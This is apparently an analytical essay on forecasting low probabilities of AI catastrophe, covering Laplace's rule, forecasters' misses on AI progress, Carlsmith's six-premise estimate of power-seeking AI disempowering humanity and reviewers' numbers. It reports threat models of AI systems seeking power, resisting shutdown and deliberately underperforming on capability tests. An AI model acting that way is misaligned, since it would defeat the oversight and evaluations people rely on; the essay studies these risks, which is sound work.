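Laplace's rule of succession turns a run of quiet trials into an estimate instead of an upper limit. It assumes that the event has some fixed but unknown rate, and that before the first trial every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the event has then happened s times in n trials, its probability on the next one is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the frequency after adding one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the record. If the event has never occurred, the formula gives 1/(n + 2), as in the earlier examples. That is never zero, so it satisfies Cromwell's rule. After 3,000 trials with no occurrences, it gives 0.03%, a third of the limit from the rule of three.

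After n trials without an occurrence, the chance of at least one in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). Applied to AI, this formula gives very different results depending on the starting date. If one counts the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be 74/145, or 51%. If one counts only the four years since the release of ChatGPT, it would be 74/79, or 94%. Counting days instead of years makes little difference, but the formula provides no basis for choosing the starting date.

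Laplace used his rule of succession to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the Sun would rise the next day, given 5,000 years of sunrises. He knew that the rule was for people who knew only how many times it had risen, and added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident.

With AI, the extra knowledge undermines the count, because the rule requires every trial to have the same unknown rate. No theory of AI risk implies that a chess program of 1975 could have killed a tenth of humanity, so its failure to do so is no evidence against any of them. Recent years also differ from one another. AI scored 40% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The systems that caused no catastrophe in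 2025 were therefore weaker than those people will use in 2027.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is evidence against forecasts that expected one by now, but its strength depends on the probabilities they gave. Suppose one person gave each of the past four years a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and another gave each year 0.1%. The probability of four years without one was 66% on the first view and 99.6% on the second, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the second is only about 1.5. If the first person had instead expected the danger to begin only with much more capable systems, the ratio would be close to 1.

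### The Olympiad and three benchmarks

Forecasts about what AI will be able to do are easier to check, because some of their deadlines have passed. In 2022, forecasters in the XPT estimated when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025. The forecasters also estimated how high AI would score on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

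| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, which makes both look almost equally wrong. The log scores are 3.8 and 2.5, a gap that reflects the experts giving the actual outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

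A 2.3% forecast isn't discredited when the event happens, since about one in 43 events with that probability should happen. A forecaster who correctly gives 2% to each of 34 unrelated events has an even chance of seeing at least one of them. But here all four events happened, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely they are connected. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' numbers and one in 500 on the experts', so the combined evidence would favour the experts' view by 65 to 1.

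The four results were clearly not independent, since faster progress in language models could produce all of them. If an Olympiad gold by 2025 always came with the three high benchmark scores, the superforecasters' probability for all four would have been 2.3%, and the evidence would favour the experts by only 3.7 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between that and the one that assumes independence, probably much closer to 3.7 to 1. The four misses are good evidence that forecasters in 2022 underestimated the pace of AI, but weak evidence that they are bad at judging probabilities in general.

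The Olympiad question has a further problem. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that forecasts of events that can happen at any time look too low if they are judged before the last deadline. Events that happen early are counted, while questions about events that haven't happened yet are still open and left out. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Even that forecaster's probabilities seemed systematically too low until every deadline had passed.

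The effect also appeared in 435,259 real forecasts on 2,018 events, which Lehmann collected from Metaculus. Only 35 of the events had happened before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them made events seem 1.47 percentage points more frequent for the same forecasts. That shift is small relative to a forecast of 40% but very large relative to a forecast of 1%.

If no AI system had reached gold standard by mid-2025, the Olympiad question would presumably still be open, and nobody would be citing the superforecasters' 2.3%. The three benchmark questions show the same pattern with less extreme numbers, and they would have resolved either way because they asked for the best score by a set date. As a remedy, Lehmann prefers asking forecasters for a probability for each year, so that researchers can grade the years that have already passed.

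### The Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, and until 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054.

AI solved two of them in the autumn of 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day (Lean and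 Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check that found no errors, and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

The day before the Riemann announcement, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters had that summer given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem during the year. By then the Navier–Stokes result had already proved them wrong. Alexander doesn't say where the 5% comes from, so it is hard to know what would have counted as a solution. The LEAP panel's forecasts show how much the criteria for a solution can matter.

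In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. The median expert forecast in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some forecasters gave low numbers because they thought the problems needed deep new concepts, which language models could not produce. Others did so because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award.

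Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, relied on the second reason. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute had declared it solved. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear in print before the end of 2025 and receive the institute's approval almost immediately. He therefore lowered his forecast for 2027 to 2%, and was pleased to find a detail that let him "extremize in a way that will reflect well on my Brier score". His forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median.

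On Mayland's strict reading of the question, his 2% is still very likely to score well, because the institute can't recognise a proof from the autumn of 2026 before the autumn of 2028. If the question resolves negatively, his Brier penalty will be 0.0004, against 0.01 for someone who gave the experts' median of 10%. But anybody who took his 2% as a judgement of how good AI would be at mathematics would have been badly misled. Some forecasters gave a similar number because they thought AI incapable of such work. They were proved wrong within about a year, but they will score about as well as Mayland if the question resolves on the strict reading.

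Another version of the question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires an AI that works on its own and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's work with Claude may not meet either condition. Before the Navier–Stokes result, the question's 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035.

Some low forecasts about the same problems were right under any interpretation. The Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The median of 73 forecasters was 1%, and it didn't happen. Few people remember a forecast like that, whereas the 5% forecast became an example as soon as it failed. Collecting only the failures makes it look as if forecasters are always surprised.

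### Forecasts that were too slow, and some that were too fast

Todd's review covers a wider range of forecasts from the 18 months to October 2026, including Todd's own. Todd judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, and calls that forecast "woefully off".

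Most of the forecasts in the review are for quantities, such as a benchmark score on a given date. They are relevant to extreme probabilities because someone whose central estimate is much too low will usually give a tiny probability to what happens. The table lists some of them alongside the XPT's forecasts about climate technology, which were wrong in the opposite direction.

| Forecast | Outcome |
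|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| XPT superforecasters: hydrogen from renewable electricity costs $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 | $7.50 |
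| XPT experts: $3.50 per kilogram | $7.50 |
| XPT superforecasters: machines take 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 | 10,000 tonnes |
| XPT experts: 600,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

The XPT's forecasters didn't underestimate every new technology. They overestimated carbon capture by factors of 32 and 60. The superforecasters' caution made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on both climate questions. Generalizing from the AI results to expect every technology to arrive early would have made the climate forecasts worse.

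The review also includes successful forecasts. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd expected AI systems to handle six-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and considers that forecast on track. The median forecast in the review for the two companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of the year, may turn out too high.

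Todd's explanation for the misses matters more than their number, because the misses are mostly evidence about one trend. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier rate, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between. That was reasonable, but the faster trend continued, and many forecasts were too low for the same reason.

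Todd's second mistake was not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points sees a model improve from 2% to 4% and expects 6% next, when continued doubling would lead to 8%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

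The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether accuracy on the XPT's short-range questions was correlated with views on the various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed about the risk of extinction, the rest of us could have given more weight to their estimates.

Accuracy also differed little between the tournament's groups. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts on their own subjects did almost equally well. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, while the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts.

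Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events that did not occur. A rule that always predicts no change is hard to outscore over a few uneventful years. But it would have missed every catastrophe in history, so its good score does not justify using it to forecast extinction.

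Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned of this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), before the XPT began. Tournaments work well when forecasters soon learn how accurate they were. Feedback on existential risk is slow, though, and few short-range questions can stand in for the long-range one; questions about Olympiad medals and hydrogen prices, for example, are poor substitutes for a question about extinction.

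The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and at least one of them drew an extreme forecast about AI. That question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts. If he doesn't, it will be less than 1.1 in favour of the superforecasters, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

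For now, the errors in AI forecasts matter to catastrophe estimates mainly because they affect how fast we should expect progress to be. They are a reason to be less sure that AI won't be able to do something by a given date, and many low estimates of risk depend on assuming that it won't. Someone who accepts the median LEAP expert's estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 (0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid), and considers only those two speeds, gets an overall risk of 0.17% if she gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If she raises that chance to 50% because of the forecasting record, her risk estimate roughly triples, to 0.54%. To raise it much further, she would have to change her mind about how dangerous rapid progress is, and the forecasting record contains almost no evidence about that.

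## How an extreme input moves through a chain of premises

Someone who combines a view on how fast AI will improve with a view on how dangerous rapid progress would be is using a small decomposed model. She has split one hard question into premises, given each a probability and combined the probabilities by a rule. Depending on the rule, an extreme input can determine the answer or barely change it.

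### Products and alternative routes

If a catastrophe requires every premise to be true, the rule is multiplication:

P(all true) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of one premise, assuming the earlier ones hold. An input of zero makes the answer zero. The answer is proportional to each input, so entering 0.1% instead of 1% for any premise makes the answer ten times smaller. An input of 1 has the same effect as leaving the premise out.

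When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of its premises, very low probabilities affect the result far more than very high ones. Raising a probability from 99% to 100% increases the result by about a hundredth of its value, while lowering one from 1% to 0.01% divides the result by a hundred. The result can never exceed the smallest probability, so if one of ten premises is put at 0.1%, the result is at most 0.1%, even if the other nine are at 99%.

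The reverse holds when any one of several routes is enough. If the routes are independent, the rule is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose three independent routes to a disaster have probabilities of 1%, 2% and 95%. The chance that at least one occurs is 95.1%, and deleting the first two lowers it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A route with probability zero would have no effect on this total, and one with probability one would make the disaster certain whatever the other probabilities were. The chance of avoiding the disaster depends heavily on how close the third route is to certainty. If its probability rises from 95% to 99.5%, the chance of avoiding all three routes falls tenfold, from 4.9% to 0.49%.

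Multiplying the probabilities can give the wrong answer if the forecaster judges each premise on its own instead of assuming the earlier ones hold. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of skimping on safety tests and a 10% chance of skimping on monitoring. If companies that do one always do the other, the chance of both is 10%, but multiplying the two figures gives 1%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

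The best-known product of this kind in the AI debate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The paper estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Its argument concerns "APS" systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer great power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

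| Premise, each given the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
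| 5. This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the six inputs is extreme, and Carlsmith called the resulting 5% "highly-unstable". A footnote gave a range of 0.1% to 40%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to above 10%. The note announcing this gives no new probabilities for the individual premises, but a moderate change, such as raising both of the 40% inputs to 57%, would be enough to double the product.

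Raising premise 6 from 95% to 100% increases the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. Even someone who now considers premise 1 certain would get only 7.9% if she left the other inputs alone. She might want to change them, though, because early arrival could also affect the later premises, for example by leaving less time for safety research.

### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and most of them supplied their own inputs. The table lists those who gave a number for every premise. The reviewers' stated totals didn't have to equal the product of their inputs.

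| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
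| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

David Thorstad, a philosopher, thought premise 1 more likely than Carlsmith did and premise 6 slightly more likely too. Yet his total is about one in 4.5 million, some 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Two inputs account for most of that gap:

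| Change to Thorstad's inputs | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00002% |
| Premise 5 becomes 40% | 0.002% |
| Premise 3 becomes 40% | 0.009% |
| Both become 40% | 0.7% |

Changing premises 3 and 5 raises the total 32,000-fold, because 40% is 400 times 0.1% and 80 times 0.5%. The other four inputs together change it only about sevenfold. Most of the disagreement between Thorstad and Carlsmith therefore comes from premises 3 and 5.

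In his review, Thorstad wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He was also sceptical that AI systems would disempower humanity permanently. He later developed the first objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he points out that even if power would be useful to an AI system, the argument must also show that the system would pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

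Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He argues that such cases often involve very simple systems, whereas a language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the instruction better than the agent understood its task, though a chatbot's account of what it would do is weaker evidence than its behaviour.

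Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, it shows that shuffling an agent's values among the possible outcomes mostly produces values that favour keeping options open over being shut down. He replies that counting the possible values doesn't show which ones training will produce. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady crossing the street, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

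These arguments bear directly on premise 3. They also bear on premise 5, because they give reasons to doubt that AI systems would want that much power. But they are mainly objections to other people's arguments, so they don't establish how far below 40% a doubter's estimate should be.

Misunderstanding a question can change an estimate as much as disagreeing about the answer. The second anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, gave a total below 0.001%. For premise 1, the compilers of the table couldn't tell whether the reviewer meant more than 99% or more than 0.99%, a hundredfold difference that changes the product by the same factor. For premise 6, the reviewer gave far less than 0.1%, while everyone else who answered gave between 50% and 98%. The compilers wondered whether the reviewer had misread the premise.

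### When the product and the judgement disagree

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, was surprised that his inputs implied a total probability of only 0.4%. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he writes that he would have predicted a couple of per cent, about five times as much. He says the long chain of premises might have biased his answer downwards, even if the argument really does have many necessary steps. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this worry.

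Garfinkel can infer from the mismatch that either his inputs or his overall impression needs to change, but he can't tell which. People who have never multiplied six numbers together may well overestimate the result, but they may also underestimate each input when they look at it alone.

Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall figure of 65% and attributed the difference to the bias in such chains. His inputs for premises 1 and 3 are 77% and 75%, so even if the other four were certain, the product would be only 58%. To reach 65%, he has to raise at least one of those two or believe in routes to catastrophe that bypass some of the six premises. If he stands by all six inputs, those other routes must lead to catastrophe in about 38% of the futures where at least one premise fails.

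An unsigned comment on Carlsmith's earlier post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, tests his 5% estimate in two steps. The commenter puts the chance of APS systems by 2035 at 60%, considers anything below 30% unreasonable, and expects Carlsmith to accept at least 10%. If the systems arrive that early, the commenter puts the chance of catastrophe at about 50%. Multiplying the two gives 30% with the commenter's 60%, and 5% with the 10% minimum. Even the lower result equals Carlsmith's full estimate, before counting any risk from systems that arrive between 2035 and 2070.

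This check is useful, but having fewer steps doesn't make it more accurate. Its second input combines Carlsmith's premises 2 to 6 into a single judgement, and Carlsmith's probabilities for those five premises multiply to 7.9%. The shorter chain makes the disagreement between 50% and 7.9% easier to see, but doesn't settle it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the suspected bias the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump, who went on to win it, a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall.

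The example shows how the method can go wrong, though one such success doesn't refute a 2% forecast. A candidate who survives three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the fourth should be better than they seemed at the start. If the six probabilities had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, their product would have been 14%.

A second source of error is reluctance to call any stage nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90% can give at most 35% to a ten-stage event and 12% to a twenty-stage one, however obvious the stages are, so caution at every stage produces an extreme total. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the same arithmetic in a five-stage argument for optimism about AI, in which even a 90% chance of things going wrong at each stage gives only a 59% chance overall. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* argues that this estimate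 commits the multiple-stage fallacy. The 59% is correct if each stage offers a separate one-in-ten chance of escape, but a pessimist would dispute that assumption.

A commenter on the reviews of Carlsmith's report notes that a forecaster could add dozens of true but pointless premises to any model, such as "the universe has not been destroyed by vacuum decay". If she capped each one at 99% out of modesty, ten would lower the product by about 10% and a hundred by 63%. Yet nobody objects when she leaves such premises out, which is the same as giving them a probability of 1. The commenter concludes that people should hesitate more over a very low input in a product than over a very high one. This is sensible advice about where to spend effort, since a very low input changes the answer more. But high inputs can still be mistaken, because a forecaster can also leave out a premise that is seriously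 in doubt.

The third error is to forget that an event can happen without passing through every listed stage. Carlsmith thought that any catastrophe of the kind in question would involve premises 4, 5 and 6, but was less sure that it would involve premises 2 and 3. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity rather than a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk. On that view, including them would at most double the 5%.

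### Which outcome needs everything to go right

Nate Soares, who also worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of the wrong set of conditions. In Carlsmith's model, humanity escapes this kind of catastrophe if any one of six premises is false. Soares thinks survival requires many things to go right, because developers must solve the technical problem, apply the solution in time and keep everyone else from making a fatal mistake. He merged Carlsmith's later premises and multiplied 85%, 95% and 95% to get a 77% chance of catastrophe.

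Choosing whether to list the conditions for catastrophe or for survival can reverse the conclusion for someone who makes each judgement casually. Suppose these are the only two outcomes, and a woman gives 80% to each of six conditions for catastrophe. Their product is 26%. She then gives 80% to each of five conditions for survival, for a product of 33%, which implies a 67% chance of catastrophe. Her probabilities for the two outcomes should add up to 100%, but they add up to 59%, an inconsistency she would not have seen from either list alone.

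Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made the related point that Carlsmith's premises encourage a reader to imagine a particular AI system and ask whether it would disempower humanity. Lifland prefers to think of "win conditions", a board-game term for positions from which a player can be fairly confident of winning. For AI, a win condition would be a world in which nobody is likely to deploy a dangerous system in future. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying one, there is a 64% chance that at least one does, but a reader who pictures a single developer will think of 5%.

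Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where no one deploys such systems, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future was too broad because it would also require estimates of human misuse and of risks unrelated to AI. Carlsmith did add an appendix that recasts the argument with fewer premises and also states it as an argument for survival.

Defenders of long chains reply that some events do need many conditions. A lottery player must match all six numbers to win the jackpot, so multiplying the chances of each match is not a fallacy. Good forecasters of world politics often break a question into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. A border incident makes war easy to imagine, but war follows only if governments retaliate, diplomacy fails and neither side backs down. A forecaster who doesn't list these conditions may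 overlook how many there are.

A long chain of premises can still give a good estimate. That depends on whether each number takes account of the earlier steps, whether the forecaster was willing to write 99% where she believed it, and how likely the outcome is by a route outside the chain. A forecaster can test all three by also writing the argument for the opposite outcome.

### Ten moderate inputs and a total of 0.4%

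A product of probabilities can be extreme even if none of the individual probabilities is. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered an Open Philanthropy essay contest with *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They defined transformative AGI, roughly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

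| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| People invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour for human-equivalent work | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
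| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The lowest input is 16%, and the typical one (the geometric mean) is 58%. The typical input would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%.

Critics argued that the steps were labelled as conditional but their probabilities were not properly conditional. By the third step, the forecaster should be imagining a world where people know how to build AGI and how to teach it faster than they teach humans. Investors in that world would have strong reasons to pay for chip factories and power stations, and early AGIs, even expensive ones, could help design cheaper chips and better robots. The steps on cost, robots and production should therefore seem much more likely than they do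 from the present. Their probabilities of 16%, 60% and 46% multiply to 4.4%. If they rose to 50%, 80% and 80%, they would multiply to 32%, and the probability of the whole chain would rise about sevenfold, to 2.9%.

The criticism doesn't show that these higher numbers are right. Factories take years to build even when money is plentiful, so an AGI invented in 2042 would leave little time to build them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right that the deadline constrains several steps at once. But the shared deadline is another way the steps depend on each other, and it makes the total very sensitive to when the first step happens.

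By late 2026 the first two steps look considerably more likely, given the jump in FrontierMath scores and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. Neither result shows that AI can do nearly all valuable work, but 60% now looks low for the invention of suitable algorithms within the next 17 years. The rapid gains in mathematics also support the second step, at least for skills that a system can practise on a computer with automatic checking.

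The cost step is harder to judge. An AI system can already do many writing and programming tasks for far less than $25 an hour, but this step concerns the cost of a system that can replace a person at almost everything, and no such system exists yet. AI's ability to prove mathematical theorems is very little evidence about whether robots will be cheap.

The last five steps have become slightly more likely because time has passed without any of the listed dangers derailing AI. Their combined probability was originally 38%. If the danger is spread evenly over the period, about three and a half uneventful years raise that to 44% or 45%. Also raising the first two steps to 90% and 80% would bring the total to 1.4%, which is above the paper's 1% but still small. Raising the cost step from 16% to 80% as well would bring it to 7%. Most of the remaining pessimism about the date would then come from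 the estimates for robots, chips and power.

### A model that uses ranges

Recent models of AI risk multiply estimates together, allow for alternative routes to an outcome, and use ranges instead of single numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe such a method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which the non-profit SaferAI has developed mainly for cyberattacks. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage it does. They then split the chance of success into steps.

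Suppose an attacker can enter a company's network by tricking an employee (60% likely to work) or by exploiting a software flaw (30%), and then has to install malicious code (50%). If the two ways in are independent, the attacker has a 72% chance of getting in (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) and a 36% chance of completing the attack (0.72 × 0.5). Murray and colleagues call a step an OR gate if any one of its conditions is enough, and an AND gate if all of them are required.

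The modelers take several precautions against the problems of long chains. They leave out steps that would help the attacker but aren't necessary, and they avoid counting the same cause of failure twice by listing it under only one step. They also stop dividing a step when naming the specific routes would introduce more error than asking an expert about the whole step. This often happens when data exist on the overall outcome but not on how it comes about. An expert judging a whole step may also allow for routes that no diagram would include.

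For each input, experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss and revise their answers. When the input is a probability, the modellers fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, to each expert's answers. This curve can't put all its weight on exactly 0 or 1, so an expert's judgement can't enter the calculation as a strict zero. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every input and calculates the total, producing a range of totals.

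In each round, all the values come from the same expert, which preserves the connections between that person's answers. If a pessimist gives 90% to each of two steps and an optimist gives 10% to each, taking both values from the same expert yields an average product of 41%. Mixing their answers at random would yield 25%, because some draws would combine the pessimist's answer on one step with the optimist's answer on the other.

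Murray and colleagues don't ask experts how AI would change a step that already has a success rate above 85% without it. Even raising that rate to 100% would increase the product of the steps' probabilities by less than 18%, so the experts' time is better spent on steps with lower probabilities.

To see whether reviewers would notice a bad input, researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the written reasons for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. The trial involved only one expert, and cybersecurity has long records of past attacks, so the result doesn't show that a reviewer could spot a false number in a model of AI takeover.

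The model's structure still contains some strict zeros and ones. Modellers normally add a "leak" term to an OR gate to cover routes they haven't listed. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge they may have missed some routes. Leaving out the leak matters much more when the model's answer is tiny. In the company network example, a 1% leak would raise the chance of entry only from 72% to 72.3%. But if the two known routes each had a probability of one in 10,000, the same leak would raise the total about fiftyfold, from 0.02% to 1.02%.

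The method also assumes that tests of AI systems measure their abilities correctly. If testers don't try hard enough to bring out an ability, or if a system deliberately performs badly, the estimates based on those tests will all be too low. The method effectively gives this assumption a probability of 1, so it doesn't appear among the inputs. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such a failure, if a later model included it, would influence the result more than any other parameter.

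## Uncertain inputs, and combining experts who disagree by orders of magnitude

A forecaster who enters 50% for a premise may think that if she had heard every argument, she would be at either 10% or 90%, but she doesn't know which. She can put this into a model by replacing the 50% with both values, each with a weight of one half. These weighted values form a distribution. The ranges that SaferAI collects from its experts are smoother distributions.

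### The mean and the typical result

Suppose a catastrophe requires six premises to be true, and she is torn in this way about each, independently. The result depends on how many of the premises should be assigned a probability of only 10%.

| Premises at 10% | Chance of this case | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.073% |
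| 4 | 23.4% | 0.0081% |
| 5 or 6 | 10.9% | 0.0009% or less |

If she weights each result by its chance, the mean is 1.6%, exactly what she would get by multiplying six inputs of 50%. The same holds for any independent inputs. If X and Y are two of them, and E stands for the mean, then

E[XY] = Σ P(x) P(y) xy = Σ P(x) x × Σ P(y) y = E[X] × E[Y]

Independence lets her write the chance of a pair of values as P(x) × P(y). So spreading out the inputs doesn't change the mean of their product, as long as each input keeps the same mean.

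The median result is 0.073%, about a twentieth of the mean, and 89% of the cases fall below the mean. The top row has only a one in 64 chance but contributes more than half of the mean. The results are lopsided because a low input affects a product far more than a high one does.

### Premises that move together

Now suppose there are only two premises, and each is equally likely to deserve 0.1% or 99.9%. If they vary independently, the probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If they always deserve the same value, it is

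½ × 0.999² + ½ × 0.001² = 49.9%

If one always deserves the high value when the other deserves the low one, the probability is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.1%. The inputs average 50% in all three cases. The general formula is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the inputs tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. With six premises the gap widens: the joint probability is 1.6% if they vary independently and 49.7% if they move together.

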